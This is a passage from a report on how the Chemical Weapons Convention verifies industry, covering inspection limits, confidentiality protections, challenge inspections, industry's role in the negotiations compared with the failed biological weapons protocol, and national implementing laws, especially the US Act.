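| Maximum inspections of one site | Two a year | Two a year | Two a year |

Checking for diversion is an express aim only at Schedule 2 sites. At a phosgene plant, Part VIII does not require inspectors to trace where the product went, although a buyer could use phosgene as a weapon without processing it further. Their main aim there is to check that the equipment is not making nerve agents, mustard gas or other Schedule 1 chemicals.

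Governments can give inspectors more access than the treaty requires. At Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities, inspectors can see records only by agreement, yet the UK National Authority tells British companies in both categories to have the previous year's production, sales and stock records ready. A less cooperative government could comply with the treaty and show much less.

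### The yearly cap and India's 642 sites

Parts VIII and IX also limit the combined number of inspections of Schedule 3 and other facilities that one state can receive in a calendar year. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards it.

India shows the effect of the fixed ceiling of 20 inspections. NACWC's *Declarations* lists 40 Schedule 3 facilities and 602 other facilities for 2023, a total of 642. Five per cent of that total plus three is 35.1, but the ceiling means India may receive only 20 inspections, about one for every 32 sites. A state with 20 such sites may receive four, or one for every five. The formula reaches the ceiling at 340 sites, and each additional site lowers the share that inspectors can visit.

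The counts in NACWC's *Verification* suggest that the cap limits inspections in practice. India's inspections in the two categories reached 20 in 2014 and 2017 and have never exceeded that number. In 2023, India had 16 inspections for 642 declared sites, or about one for every 40. Some of those sites were too small for routine inspection, so the rest were somewhat more likely to be inspected. India's 36 Schedule 2 facilities had six inspections that year, or one for every six facilities.

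The cap keeps inspections from overburdening large chemical industries. But it also means the countries with the most plants, and so the most places to hide illicit production, have the lowest inspection rates for these two categories. A clean declaration from a particular Indian plant should give other governments only limited reassurance, because inspectors may not visit the plant for decades.

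### Keeping secrets on the site

The first protection is a limit on what inspectors may ask for. Article VIII of the Convention requires the OPCW to verify compliance in the least intrusive way that still achieves its purpose on time, and to request only the data it needs. The Confidentiality Annex also bars inspectors from recording information they come across by chance that has no bearing on compliance. An inspector who notices a new catalyst while checking a tank is supposed to leave it out of the notes, but may still remember it.

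A facility agreement is a written arrangement between the state and the OPCW that turns these principles into rules for one site. It is based on a model that all members have approved. For a Schedule 2 site, inspectors draft the agreement during the initial inspection, and the two sides then have 90 days to conclude it. Part VII requires it to specify how frequent and intensive inspections will be. The Confidentiality Annex also requires it to cover which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see, how samples are handled, how instruments are used and how confidential papers are stored on site.

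The agreement covers the company's buildings, but the company is not a party to it and has to rely on its government to negotiate good terms. In return, the company knows what to expect, because the boundaries are settled before a team arrives with 48 hours' notice.

Managed access covers matters that were not settled in advance. The company may remove unrelated papers from an office, cover equipment, log off computers or limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive room. It can also let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet or building from several, so that the company does not choose the sample. UKNA advises firms to use these methods sparingly, since covering everything arouses suspicion and attracts more questions. A company that restricts access must still show by some other means that its activities comply.

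If inspectors need photographs, plans or other documents only for the plant they are inspecting, the Annex allows these to stay locked up there. The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) expects the most sensitive material, such as process diagrams, operating data and detailed customer lists, to be handled this way in most inspections. The team reads these documents on site and keeps their contents confidential, and the Secretariat has no copy that could leak. Analyzing samples on site gives similar protection, because no one in The Hague can work out a formula from a sample that stays at the plant.

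This protection leaves headquarters with less information after the visit. If a doubt arises a year later, an analyst there will have the report and the declarations, but may have to ask the government for another look at the diagram.

### Three levels of secrecy in The Hague

Data that reaches the Secretariat gets one of three classifications under the policy. "OPCW Restricted" covers information whose disclosure would harm the interests of a state or company, or the Convention itself. "OPCW Protected" covers information whose disclosure could cause substantial damage, such as inspection reports, facility agreements and unpublished facts about production processes. "OPCW Highly Protected" covers information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, such as the results of sample analysis or a list of customers with the amounts each one bought.

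The state that supplies information, such as a declaration, chooses which of the three confidentiality levels it gets. India treats inspection reports as Highly Protected, while the UK National Authority recommends giving them the same level as the site's declaration. If a government submits unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General assigns a provisional level and asks the government to confirm it. The Secretariat needs a state's written consent to lower the level of information that state supplied.

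Documents at a higher classification level are handled more strictly, but staff access depends on need to know. Seniority alone does not entitle anyone to see confidential data, and each job has a written description of the access it requires. The Secretariat must record every time an employee consults a confidential file, and it grants access to Highly Protected material in writing, case by case. A government learns at least 30 days in advance that an employee will be cleared to see data about its territory. The Secretariat must also store data in a form that does not directly identify the plant, where effective verification allows.

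The treaty bars staff from revealing confidential information even after they leave. Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years. A former inspector who revealed such information in the sixth year after leaving would still violate the treaty but not the agreement, which might make legal action against the inspector harder.

### What other governments may see

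To assure OPCW members of each other's compliance, the Confidentiality Annex entitles them to the declarations other states submit, general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification, and any other information the Convention requires all members to receive.

For industrial plants, the first item appears to let states request lists of sites, but not read whole declarations. It applies "in accordance with the provisions set forth in the Verification Annex", and those provisions call only for the lists. The following table uses that reading to divide the contents of a site declaration.

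| | Other states may have on request | Stays with the Secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Names, owners, address and main activities; the chemical; whether the plant makes, processes, consumes or otherwise handles it; any past weapons production | Building numbers; whether the plant does only this work; capacity; quantities; production periods; purposes, including types of buyer and export destinations |
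| Schedule 3 | Names, owners, address and main activities; the chemical; any past weapons production | Building numbers; production range; purposes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Name, owner, address and main activities; approximate number of plants | Production ranges; number of plants making phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemicals |

These lists also omit national totals. A government that wanted them, or a particular site's tonnage, could argue that it needed them to be assured of compliance. It would be relying on a general phrase in one annex against a detailed paragraph in another. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that each annex is as binding as the articles, so the two have equal force.

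A state cannot use classification to keep its plants off the lists. Under the OPCW policy, the Secretariat must pass on whatever the Convention requires it to share, however highly classified it is. The policy also forbids states from marking information confidential to conceal a violation.

The Secretariat shares full inspection reports only with the inspected government. Before it gives their contents to anyone else, the Annex requires it to put them into a less sensitive form where necessary. A state with a specific doubt about another can ask for more, but the Director-General generally releases confidential data for this purpose only if the state that supplied it or that it concerns agrees. The suspected government can therefore usually block the disclosure, though other states may find a refusal suspicious.

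Even unclassified data from a member cannot be published without that member's consent, according to a supplement to the declarations handbook by the OPCW (2008).

### Who bears the loss when a secret leaks

If an OPCW employee sells a plant's process data to a competitor and the plant's government alleges a breach, the Director-General must promptly investigate. The Director-General can discipline the employee and, in a serious case, waive the immunity that otherwise protects staff from national courts. Under the Annex, the organisation itself "shall not be held liable" for breaches by Secretariat staff.

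Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to the Confidentiality Commission, which the annual conference of members appoints. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page, members last revised the commission's operating procedures in November 2022. The Annex does not mention companies as parties to these disputes, so a firm would have to persuade its government to take up the case.

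The Annex does not set up a compensation fund either. Before the treaty took effect, confidentiality experts at the Preparatory Commission, which drafted the OPCW's rules, had compensation for such losses on their agenda. They reported that nobody had made any further proposal and moved on to other tasks. The company therefore bears the loss unless it can recover money from the person responsible or under its own country's law. This is a weakness in an otherwise careful system, because the company that stands to lose the most from a leak has the least say in what happens afterwards.

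### Inspections on demand

In routine inspections, inspectors check what a state has chosen to declare. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that challenge inspections complement these because they can also reach undeclared sites. No state has ever requested one, so this account is based on the treaty's text, but Britain and some other members have practised the procedure with the OPCW.

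Part X, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. If a government suspects that someone in another state is making mustard gas in an undeclared warehouse near the thiodiglycol plant, it sends the Director-General and the Executive Council a request that identifies the provisions it thinks the other state may be violating and the information behind its concern. It also supplies a site diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second if possible, and proposes a perimeter at least ten metres outside the buildings.

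The suspected state learns the location of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. No inspector may be a national of the suspected state or the accusing state. If the suspected state objects to the perimeter requested by the accusing state, it has 24 hours after the landing to propose another, which must contain all of the requested one. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing. The two sides then have another 72 hours to agree on a perimeter. If they don't, the suspected state's proposal becomes final. Inspectors must be inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of landing.

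With the minimum notice, the host state could thus have 120 hours before inspectors enter the warehouse. That is as much warning as a Schedule 3 plant gets before a routine visit, and enough to move a good deal of material. To discourage this, the state must start recording all vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. Once the team reaches the site, it takes over monitoring the exits and may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. It may also take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter.

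The precautions have gaps. The inspected state may keep the early log of vehicles leaving the site, and nobody has to keep one for up to 24 hours after the notice of inspection. Inspectors cannot search people or private cars as they leave. However, traces of chemicals may remain after drums are removed, so a plant could not count on a quick clean-up to hide them.

The team can spend up to 84 hours inside, unless the host agrees to more. The two sides negotiate access to each place. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional property rights or limits on searches. It may also take necessary measures to protect national security, but it may not use any of these grounds to hide a violation.

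Managed access works much as it does in a routine visit, but Part X describes the methods in more detail. The host can restrict sample analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If the warehouse holds drums of a secret dye ingredient, the inspectors will learn that the drums contain no mustard gas without learning the ingredient's formula.

The host can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings to enter. Suppose the site has 20 similar buildings and the team may enter five. If one building holds the illegal work, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If the work is spread over three buildings, their chance of entering at least one rises to about 60 per cent. A government with something to hide would be taking a large risk, but a suspicious neighbour would still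 have real doubts.

Whenever the host covers an object or closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The team cannot force the host to lift a cover, but it can describe the refusal in its report, which must assess how much access the team had and whether that was enough to do its job.

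The accusing state may send an observer, whose access to the site depends on the host. The observer may advise the inspectors, who must tell the observer what they find. The accusing state is responsible for protecting anything confidential the observer learns, and must ensure there are legal penalties if its observer breaks the rules.

The team has 72 hours after returning to base to submit a preliminary report, which the Director-General passes to both states and the Executive Council. Other governments thus learn far more from a challenge inspection than from a routine one. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report first and can identify confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside the Secretariat. The Secretariat must accept these requests wherever possible but makes the final decision. Detailed evidence about the suspected violation goes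 into an appendix that stays in The Hague.

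## Why the chemical industry accepted inspection and the drug industry resisted it

Before signing the Convention, governments tested locked cabinets, covered gauges and facility agreements in working factories. They negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of about 40 states in Geneva. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) dates the serious bargaining from 1980, when the Conference set up a special body on chemical weapons. In 1984 the delegates agreed on the structure of a joint draft, which they called the rolling text.

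From the late 1980s, many governments inspected sites on their own territory as if the draft convention were already in force. Egypt, France and other countries reported the results of these "national trial inspections" to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Countries had held more than 200 of them by 1993, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. That total includes inspections of military and other government sites.

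### Trials at working plants

One of the more detailed reports, from West Germany, appears in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament (1989). Government experts played the part of the international authority. On 9 February 1989, five inspectors visited a plant inside a large chemical complex. The plant made about 100 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical, in short runs, and about 30 other products the rest of the time. The inspectors wanted to confirm that the declared quantities were right and that the plant made no Schedule 1 chemicals.

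The company most wanted to protect its reaction conditions, such as temperature, pressure and additives, so the inspectors read the plant's diary with those entries covered. They checked receipts and sales lists with supplier and customer names covered, and left all papers on quantities locked up at the site.

Managers said that none of the samples should contain phosphorus, arsenic, sulfur, chlorine or aromatic compounds, so the inspectors pooled the samples and tested the mixture for all five. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, mustard gas contains sulfur and chlorine, and lewisite, another blister agent, contains arsenic. A negative result was therefore evidence that none of these agents was present, and it revealed nothing else about the plant's chemistry. The method would work less well at a thiodiglycol plant, because the legal product itself contains sulfur.

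The inspectors confirmed the declared quantities within the technical margin of error and found no trace of Schedule 1 chemicals. West Germany concluded that significant forgery was virtually impossible at this company, because so many of a large firm's documents depend on one another, but warned that this did not hold for small firms or isolated units. Another plant in the complex could also have made the same chemical without the inspectors noticing. The company had helped plan the visit, so the trial tested inspection only in the easier case of a willing host.

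The United States had held seven inspection trials by 1993, two of them simulations. In March 1990 a team inspected the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol. The company installed a locked container for drawings and documents that inspectors would need on later visits. The team left with some calculations and sketches for its report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

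A trial that September at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested the industry's main fear. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and had been told to learn as much as possible about its process. In two and a half days, just by looking at equipment and reading records, the engineer learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. This is the most worrying result from the American trials, though the Office of Technology Assessment thought it might be a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

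Governments practised challenge inspections too. The German Democratic Republic ran one at a chemical plant, and its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) favoured a step-by-step method, in which the results of each stage determine whether inspectors go on to a more intrusive one. Britain practised at government-owned sites to see whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that after four trials at military sites, Britain thought random selective access would work even where it stored nuclear weapons. The British results bear more on military secrets than on trade secrets.

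### What changed in the draft treaty

Particular clauses are hard to trace to particular trials. France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality in 1989, and the other delegations took up the idea. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the annex to suggestions from the world's chemical industry. Both accounts may be right, because by then company representatives were meeting the negotiators regularly. The agency also credits industry with the provisions that let a plant ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and to test only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals.

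Companies strongly supported facility agreements, but Sweden wanted to move away from them and inspect more plants instead. According to Greco, the agreements were too costly, and without them the Secretariat would not need to store detailed information about each plant. The final treaty kept the agreements, though mainly for Schedule 2 sites.

The chemical industry even asked for wider inspection. The draft convention concentrated on plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. In June 1991 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to include every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors, and to select plants for inspection at random. This would spread the burden more evenly across countries and make it riskier to hide weapons work in ordinary plants. In return, the associations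 wanted procedures that protected their business interests.

The negotiators adopted part of the proposal, which is why states now declare other chemical production facilities. The US government had liked the proposal at first, but realised that it would expose sensitive military sites to routine inspection and pressed for a narrower definition. On this point, American companies were asking for more inspection than their government would accept. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries.

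### The secrets at risk

The Office of Technology Assessment did the study at the request of the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress and published it in August 1993. Its staff interviewed officials and industry consultants, sent questions to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, and used the trial reports and published legal research. Outside reviewers included people from DuPont, Dow, trade associations and government laboratories. The study's findings about inspections are informed forecasts, because the treaty took effect more than three years later.

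The staff had little data on industrial espionage. They used a 1992 survey by a security association, which 246 of 5,000 companies answered. Only 11 of these were chemical companies. Eight of the 11 reported attempts to take proprietary information, with 21 incidents in all. Six of those incidents cost the companies about $86 million in total. The agency pointed out that victims were probably more likely to answer the survey.

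Its account of why small details matter is more convincing. Anyone can look up the basic way to make most bulk chemicals. A company gets its advantage from slightly better yields, purer products or lower costs, and it often keeps such improvements secret because a patent would require it to publish them. An inspector could learn some of them from an instrument panel, which may show the temperature and pressure of a reaction, or from a container label, which may name a supplier. Residue on a valve may reveal another product made with the same equipment. The agency thought small specialist firms had the most to lose, because some of them depended on a single type of reaction.

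It nevertheless concluded that inspections would add only slightly to the risk. A competitor would find it easier to hire or bribe an employee than to get a spy onto the right inspection team and past the escorts. Companies could reduce the risk further by identifying which items needed protection, planning a route that avoided them, training escorts, and keeping separate records for scheduled chemicals. A piece of tape over a gauge would often work as well as an expensive cover.

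Estimates of the cost of preparing for an inspection varied widely. The host of the first American trial put its costs at $10,000, but industry representatives distrusted that figure because real inspections would follow different procedures. The Defense Department's estimates went as high as $500,000 for a large site with secret military work, which the agency suspected was too high.

The conclusion about preparation rests on judgement. A stronger test would have sent the Monsanto engineer into a plant that had taken all of these precautions. The best practical evidence came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. No government or plant operator had ever complained that the agency had leaked a trade secret, but it dealt with far fewer plants and materials, in a less competitive industry.

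### Why the chemical associations said yes

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical capacity, had supported a ban on chemical weapons since 1978. After the First World War, by contrast, some chemical companies had successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War persuaded manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image. By 1978 they no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not lose them any business, while opposing one would badly hurt their reputation.

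The association also thought it would do better under a treaty it had helped write than under one written by others. It set up a working group of executives from ten large companies, and the group met US officials regularly. In September 1989 a conference in Canberra brought the negotiators together with representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged there to work for a global ban, and continued to meet the negotiators in Geneva. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American working group, said industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

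The European federation, CEFIC, took part in these meetings. Greco records that it wanted the proposed additional inspections to check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect confidential information. Most Western governments thought that too narrow. American companies saw an advantage in routine inspections because a government would be less likely to demand a challenge inspection, which amounts to a public accusation, at a plant that inspectors already visited.

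Trade was another reason for companies to want their governments in the treaty. For the first three years after it took effect, companies exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty needed a certificate that the buyer would use them only for permitted purposes. After that, members had to stop trading these chemicals with non-members. If the United States had stayed out, its companies would have lost this trade with every member. Companies also hoped that the United States would loosen its export controls on sales to other members once it joined, although the Office of Technology Assessment warned that this might take a decade.

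Once the United States joined, the ban would cost its companies little, because the agency expected only minor customers such as Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea to stay out. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1997 client advisory from the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro, ranked trade restrictions well below lost secrets among the concerns of the firm's clients. The agency also does not list trade among the reasons the association changed its position in 1978. The ban probably did more to make companies want ratification in the 1990s than to bring them into the talks.

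The companies that accepted inspection were mostly large. They already employed many people to report to environmental regulators and expected to need no significant extra staff for the treaty. Small firms faced a heavier burden for their size, and many did not know that the treaty would apply to them. In early 1993, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties, but only 110 took part.

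### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Bernauer attributes this difference partly to military value. Armed forces thought the effects of germs on a battlefield were too unpredictable to be useful, but they had used gas repeatedly, so some Western governments would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons. In 1995 the members of the biological treaty began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits.

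The American drug industry opposed routine visits. Its main association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, preferred to limit inspectors to investigating specific suspicions. Drug companies shared some of the chemical companies' fears, but more money could depend on each secret. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, bringing a new drug to market in the 1980s took an average of 12 years and about $194 million. A biotechnology company may also own a microbe that it has spent years improving, and a thief who took a few cells could grow as many as needed.

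The drug industry also doubted that visits would work. A fermenter that makes a vaccine can also grow a biological weapon, so its presence proves little. Mass balance, the inspectors' main tool in a chemical plant, helps little with living organisms. Two missing tonnes of thiodiglycol would show up in a plant's records, but inspectors may not notice a missing vial of organisms, even though it may be enough to start production elsewhere. Companies could therefore imagine a visit that failed to clear them and left customers wondering about their medicines.

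The 2001 draft by the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, made large concessions to these objections. Small teams would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, for up to two days. The host government would decide how much the visitors saw, and they would have no right to take samples. Tougher investigations of a suspected plant would need approval from the new organisation's executive council. The draft also had confidentiality rules like those of the chemical treaty.

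Supporters replied that a company was unlikely to lose a microbe to visitors who could not take samples. Britain and several other countries had held practice visits at biological facilities and reported that managed access protected commercial secrets. Drug companies were also used to inspectors, sometimes foreign ones. The British medicines regulator already inspected a few American plants that made sterile drugs for sale in Britain, and it needed the company's permission to release any information. But those companies accepted inspection in return for access to the British market, and a visit under the protocol offered them no such reward.

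In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text even with changes. He argued that the text would not improve verification or deter cheating, and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The talks collapsed, and members still rely on reports to one another. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes these reports as a way for states to demonstrate good faith, and treats a verification mechanism as a future possibility.

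### How much was industry's doing

The US government repeated the drug industry's argument about business secrets, but it also had its own reasons to keep visitors out. It was expanding research on defences against biological weapons and did not want to reveal which threats it could not yet counter. In September 2001 the American press reported that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant in Nevada to test how easily someone could produce germs. The government called this work defensive, but foreign visitors might have disagreed. The government also wanted to keep its export controls, which some developing countries hoped to weaken through the protocol.

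Britain and Germany also had large drug companies, yet both were willing to continue with the text, so industry opposition was not enough by itself to make a government walk away. In the chemical negotiations, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, but that protecting national security information was a much greater problem. In both cases, the government's secrets seem to have limited inspection at least as much as companies' secrets did.

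Each limit the protocol set on what visitors could see reassured companies but also made cheating harder to detect. The United States then cited weak verification as a reason to reject the text. Chemical negotiators had more room for compromise because an inspector can check tonnages without learning how the chemicals are made.

### What two cases can show

The chemical case suggests that companies are more likely to accept inspection when they help write the rules, can try them out in their own plants, and would lose sales by staying outside the treaty, and when inspectors can check something that is not secret. Drug companies had practice visits and some influence on the text, but more of what inspectors would check was secret, and staying outside the treaty put fewer sales at risk.

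Two cases cannot establish which of these conditions mattered, because too much else differed between them. Iraq's use of mustard gas in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War gave governments strong reasons to finish the chemical treaty. As vice president, George H. W. Bush had argued in Geneva in 1984 for a verifiable ban, and he was president when the talks succeeded. The administration that rejected the biological protocol in 2001 was far more sceptical of arms control treaties.

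Governments may also have influenced the companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association took part partly to avoid facing a finished treaty it disliked. That is a good reason to cooperate when a treaty looks likely. Drug companies, whose government had its own doubts about a protocol, had less reason to expect one and so risked less by holding out.

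## How national laws make companies comply

The chemical associations could promise to support the Convention, but only a government can compel a company to file a declaration. Article VII requires every state party to adopt the measures it needs to implement the Convention "in accordance with its constitutional processes". In some countries a treaty becomes domestic law as soon as the state joins, while in others the legislature usually has to pass an act first. Even where the treaty applies automatically, it does not specify which official a company should report to or the penalty for refusing.

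*Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares how states filled this gap. Most authorised an agency to collect the data by whatever means it thought best. In New Zealand, for example, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade could order anyone to supply information by written notice. Japan and Australia instead required permits for work with scheduled chemicals, and made record-keeping and reporting conditions of the permit. Permits create more paperwork, but they give officials a list of the companies that should be reporting. Without them, officials have to find the companies themselves, and the poor turnout at the American seminars of 1993 suggests this can be hard.

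Tanzman and Kellman warned that many companies would probably not report if there were no penalties. The table gives the maximum penalties they found for not reporting.

| Country | Maximum penalty for failing to report, 2000 |
|---|---|
| Australia | One year in prison |
| Canada | Five years in prison or a fine of 500,000 Canadian dollars |
| Germany | Fine of 100,000 marks |
| New Zealand | One year in prison or a fine of 100,000 New Zealand dollars |
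| South Korea | Two years in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| Switzerland | Imprisonment or a fine of one million francs; for carelessness, six months or 100,000 francs |

Germany, like Switzerland, punished careless omissions as well as deliberate ones. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom punished only intentional or reckless failures, and accepted a reasonable excuse as a defence. A fine of 100,000 marks (about €51,000) would be small for a large chemical company, but a manager is likely to take a possible prison sentence more seriously.

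### An American declaration three years late

The United States joined the Convention before it had a law to carry it out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), and the first industry declaration was due within months. The government could not submit one because it had no power to demand the figures from companies. Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* until that October, as part of a large spending bill.

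Government agencies then argued about who would do what. President Clinton settled the question in June 1999 with an executive order that made the State Department the National Authority. The Commerce Department issued the first version of its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* on 30 December 1999, and the first industry data reached The Hague in the spring of 2000. That May, the Commerce Department reported 84 inspectable sites that handled the most sensitive chemicals and said it was still processing data on about 475 sites that made less sensitive ones (*U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month*, 2000).

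Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* blamed the delay in the US declaration on neglect and political manoeuvring between the White House and Congress, and then on the quarrel among agencies. The companies had not held it up. American officials called the missing declaration a "technical" violation, which Smithson considered a euphemism for breaking a binding treaty.

The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999, but when the American declaration did not arrive, it moved some of those inspections to other countries. This caused resentment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. By May 2000, inspectors had made more than 300 visits to industrial sites outside the United States, including some to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Smithson names Italy, China, France and Germany among the states that threatened to stop inspections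 on their territory until the United States declared its plants. These governments evidently expected other countries' companies to accept inspections if their own did.

The Commerce Department now collects and processes the companies' figures and runs the inspections, while the State Department deals with the OPCW. Goldman, a Commerce official, said in a 2002 speech that his office processed more than 700 declarations a year.

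Under the Act, anyone in the United States who makes, processes, uses, imports or exports a chemical covered by the Convention, or plans to, must keep records and submit the reports the regulations require. The government may ask only for the minimum the OPCW needs, and should avoid asking for data companies already give another agency. Congress set a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful failure to report or keep records. Anyone who does so knowingly also risks a year in prison.

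In return, the government must protect what companies tell it. The Act exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. Congressional committees, and other agencies that need the data to enforce the law, can still obtain it. The government may also release it in the national interest, but must normally give the company 30 days' notice and, if the company objects, a hearing. An official who wilfully leaks the data faces up to five years in prison. The Act extends these rules to the Technical Secretariat's staff, although the OPCW's Director-General would probably have to waive an inspector's immunity before an American court could try the case.

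### Consent, warrants and the Constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of an offence if they chose the workplace under reasonable general standards. The Senate approved the Convention on the condition that its inspections follow similar rules.

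If the thiodiglycol plant were in the United States, its owner would receive written notice of a routine inspection from the US National Authority, normally within six hours of the OPCW's notification. The owner could then refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rules make the Commerce Department responsible for seeking an administrative warrant in that case. Officials must show the judge, among other things, that:

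- the site is one that must report and that inspectors may routinely visit;
- the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures;
- it has not already had more than one routine inspection that year.

If they do, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, and the owner normally has no chance to contest it. Since a Schedule 2 site may get only 48 hours' notice, the government could have less than two days to obtain the warrant.

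The Act makes it unlawful to refuse an authorised inspection, but the owner also has a right to withhold consent. This probably means that the owner can legally refuse at first but cannot defy the warrant. An owner who defies it could face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and a year in prison for a knowing violation.

If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Much of the evidence would have to come from the accusing state, which might not want to reveal its spies or satellites to an American judge. If the judge found the evidence too weak, the government could not lawfully force the owner to admit the inspectors. The Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, so this would not in itself be a violation, but the United States would still have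 to answer the accusation some other way.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. So under the Act, a company that loses a trade secret through an inspection can sue the United States for compensation, a remedy the Convention itself does not provide. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then presents enough evidence to suggest that inspectors or OPCW officials took or revealed its secret without permission, the government has to disprove the claim. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought the company's burden of proof was too low and would encourage unfounded claims.

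When inspectors' actions make the American government liable, it can try to recover what it pays. Those inspectors face at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on loans from American banks. The same sanctions apply to any foreign company that knowingly encouraged them to leak confidential data. A foreign government that did so would lose American arms sales and economic aid for at least five years.

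Other provisions seem intended to reassure owners before an inspection. An FBI agent must accompany every team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a chemical weapons inspection should not turn into an environmental or safety inspection. Inspectors may not examine prices, research or personnel files unless the Convention requires it. The owner can help prepare for negotiations with the OPCW over the facility agreement and, as far as practicable, observe them.

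### The American exemptions and the fear of imitation

Congress also wrote three limits into the Act that the Constitution did not require. The President may refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Samples that inspectors collect in the country may not be sent to a laboratory abroad. Companies do not have to report a mixture if a Schedule 3 chemical makes up less than 80 per cent of it.

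The third limit affects ordinary companies most directly. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture that is 60 per cent a Schedule 3 chemical. That is 600 tonnes of the chemical, three times the inspection threshold. Under the 30 per cent limit that OPCW members agreed in 2000, the plant's government should declare this production, but in the United States the owner does not have to report it. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally accepted 30 per cent before Congress chose the higher figure.

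The Congressional Research Service describes the presidential veto and the ban on exporting samples as ways to protect national security and trade secrets. According to Smithson, the chemical industry had not asked for measures to reduce inspection. The veto is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the treaty, which gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection outright. The ban on exporting samples limits what independent laboratories can do when a result is disputed. A state that suspected another of a violation would have less reason to trust a test done on the other's territory.

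Smithson's main objection was that other governments would copy these limits, some because they would not accept stricter inspection than the United States did, and others because they had something to hide. The United States could hardly complain in either case. Senator Pete Domenici argued similarly that if nobody intended to use the veto, its only effect would be to encourage other countries to copy it.

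The Clinton administration replied that the veto was standard wording to guard against frivolous requests, and some officials added that no president would use it. Smithson pointed out that the treaty already has procedures to deter and punish abusive requests. Other officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory to analyse samples inside the United States. Smithson thought other members would be unlikely to approve the equipment and would doubt the results of an American laboratory testing American samples.

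There was limited evidence of imitation. Two countries told the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. At weapons storage sites, Russia and South Korea repeated almost word for word the American arguments for limiting the tagging and sampling of munitions. These cases date from the treaty's first two years, and the two countries' stated plans to copy the ban are weaker evidence than enacted laws would be.

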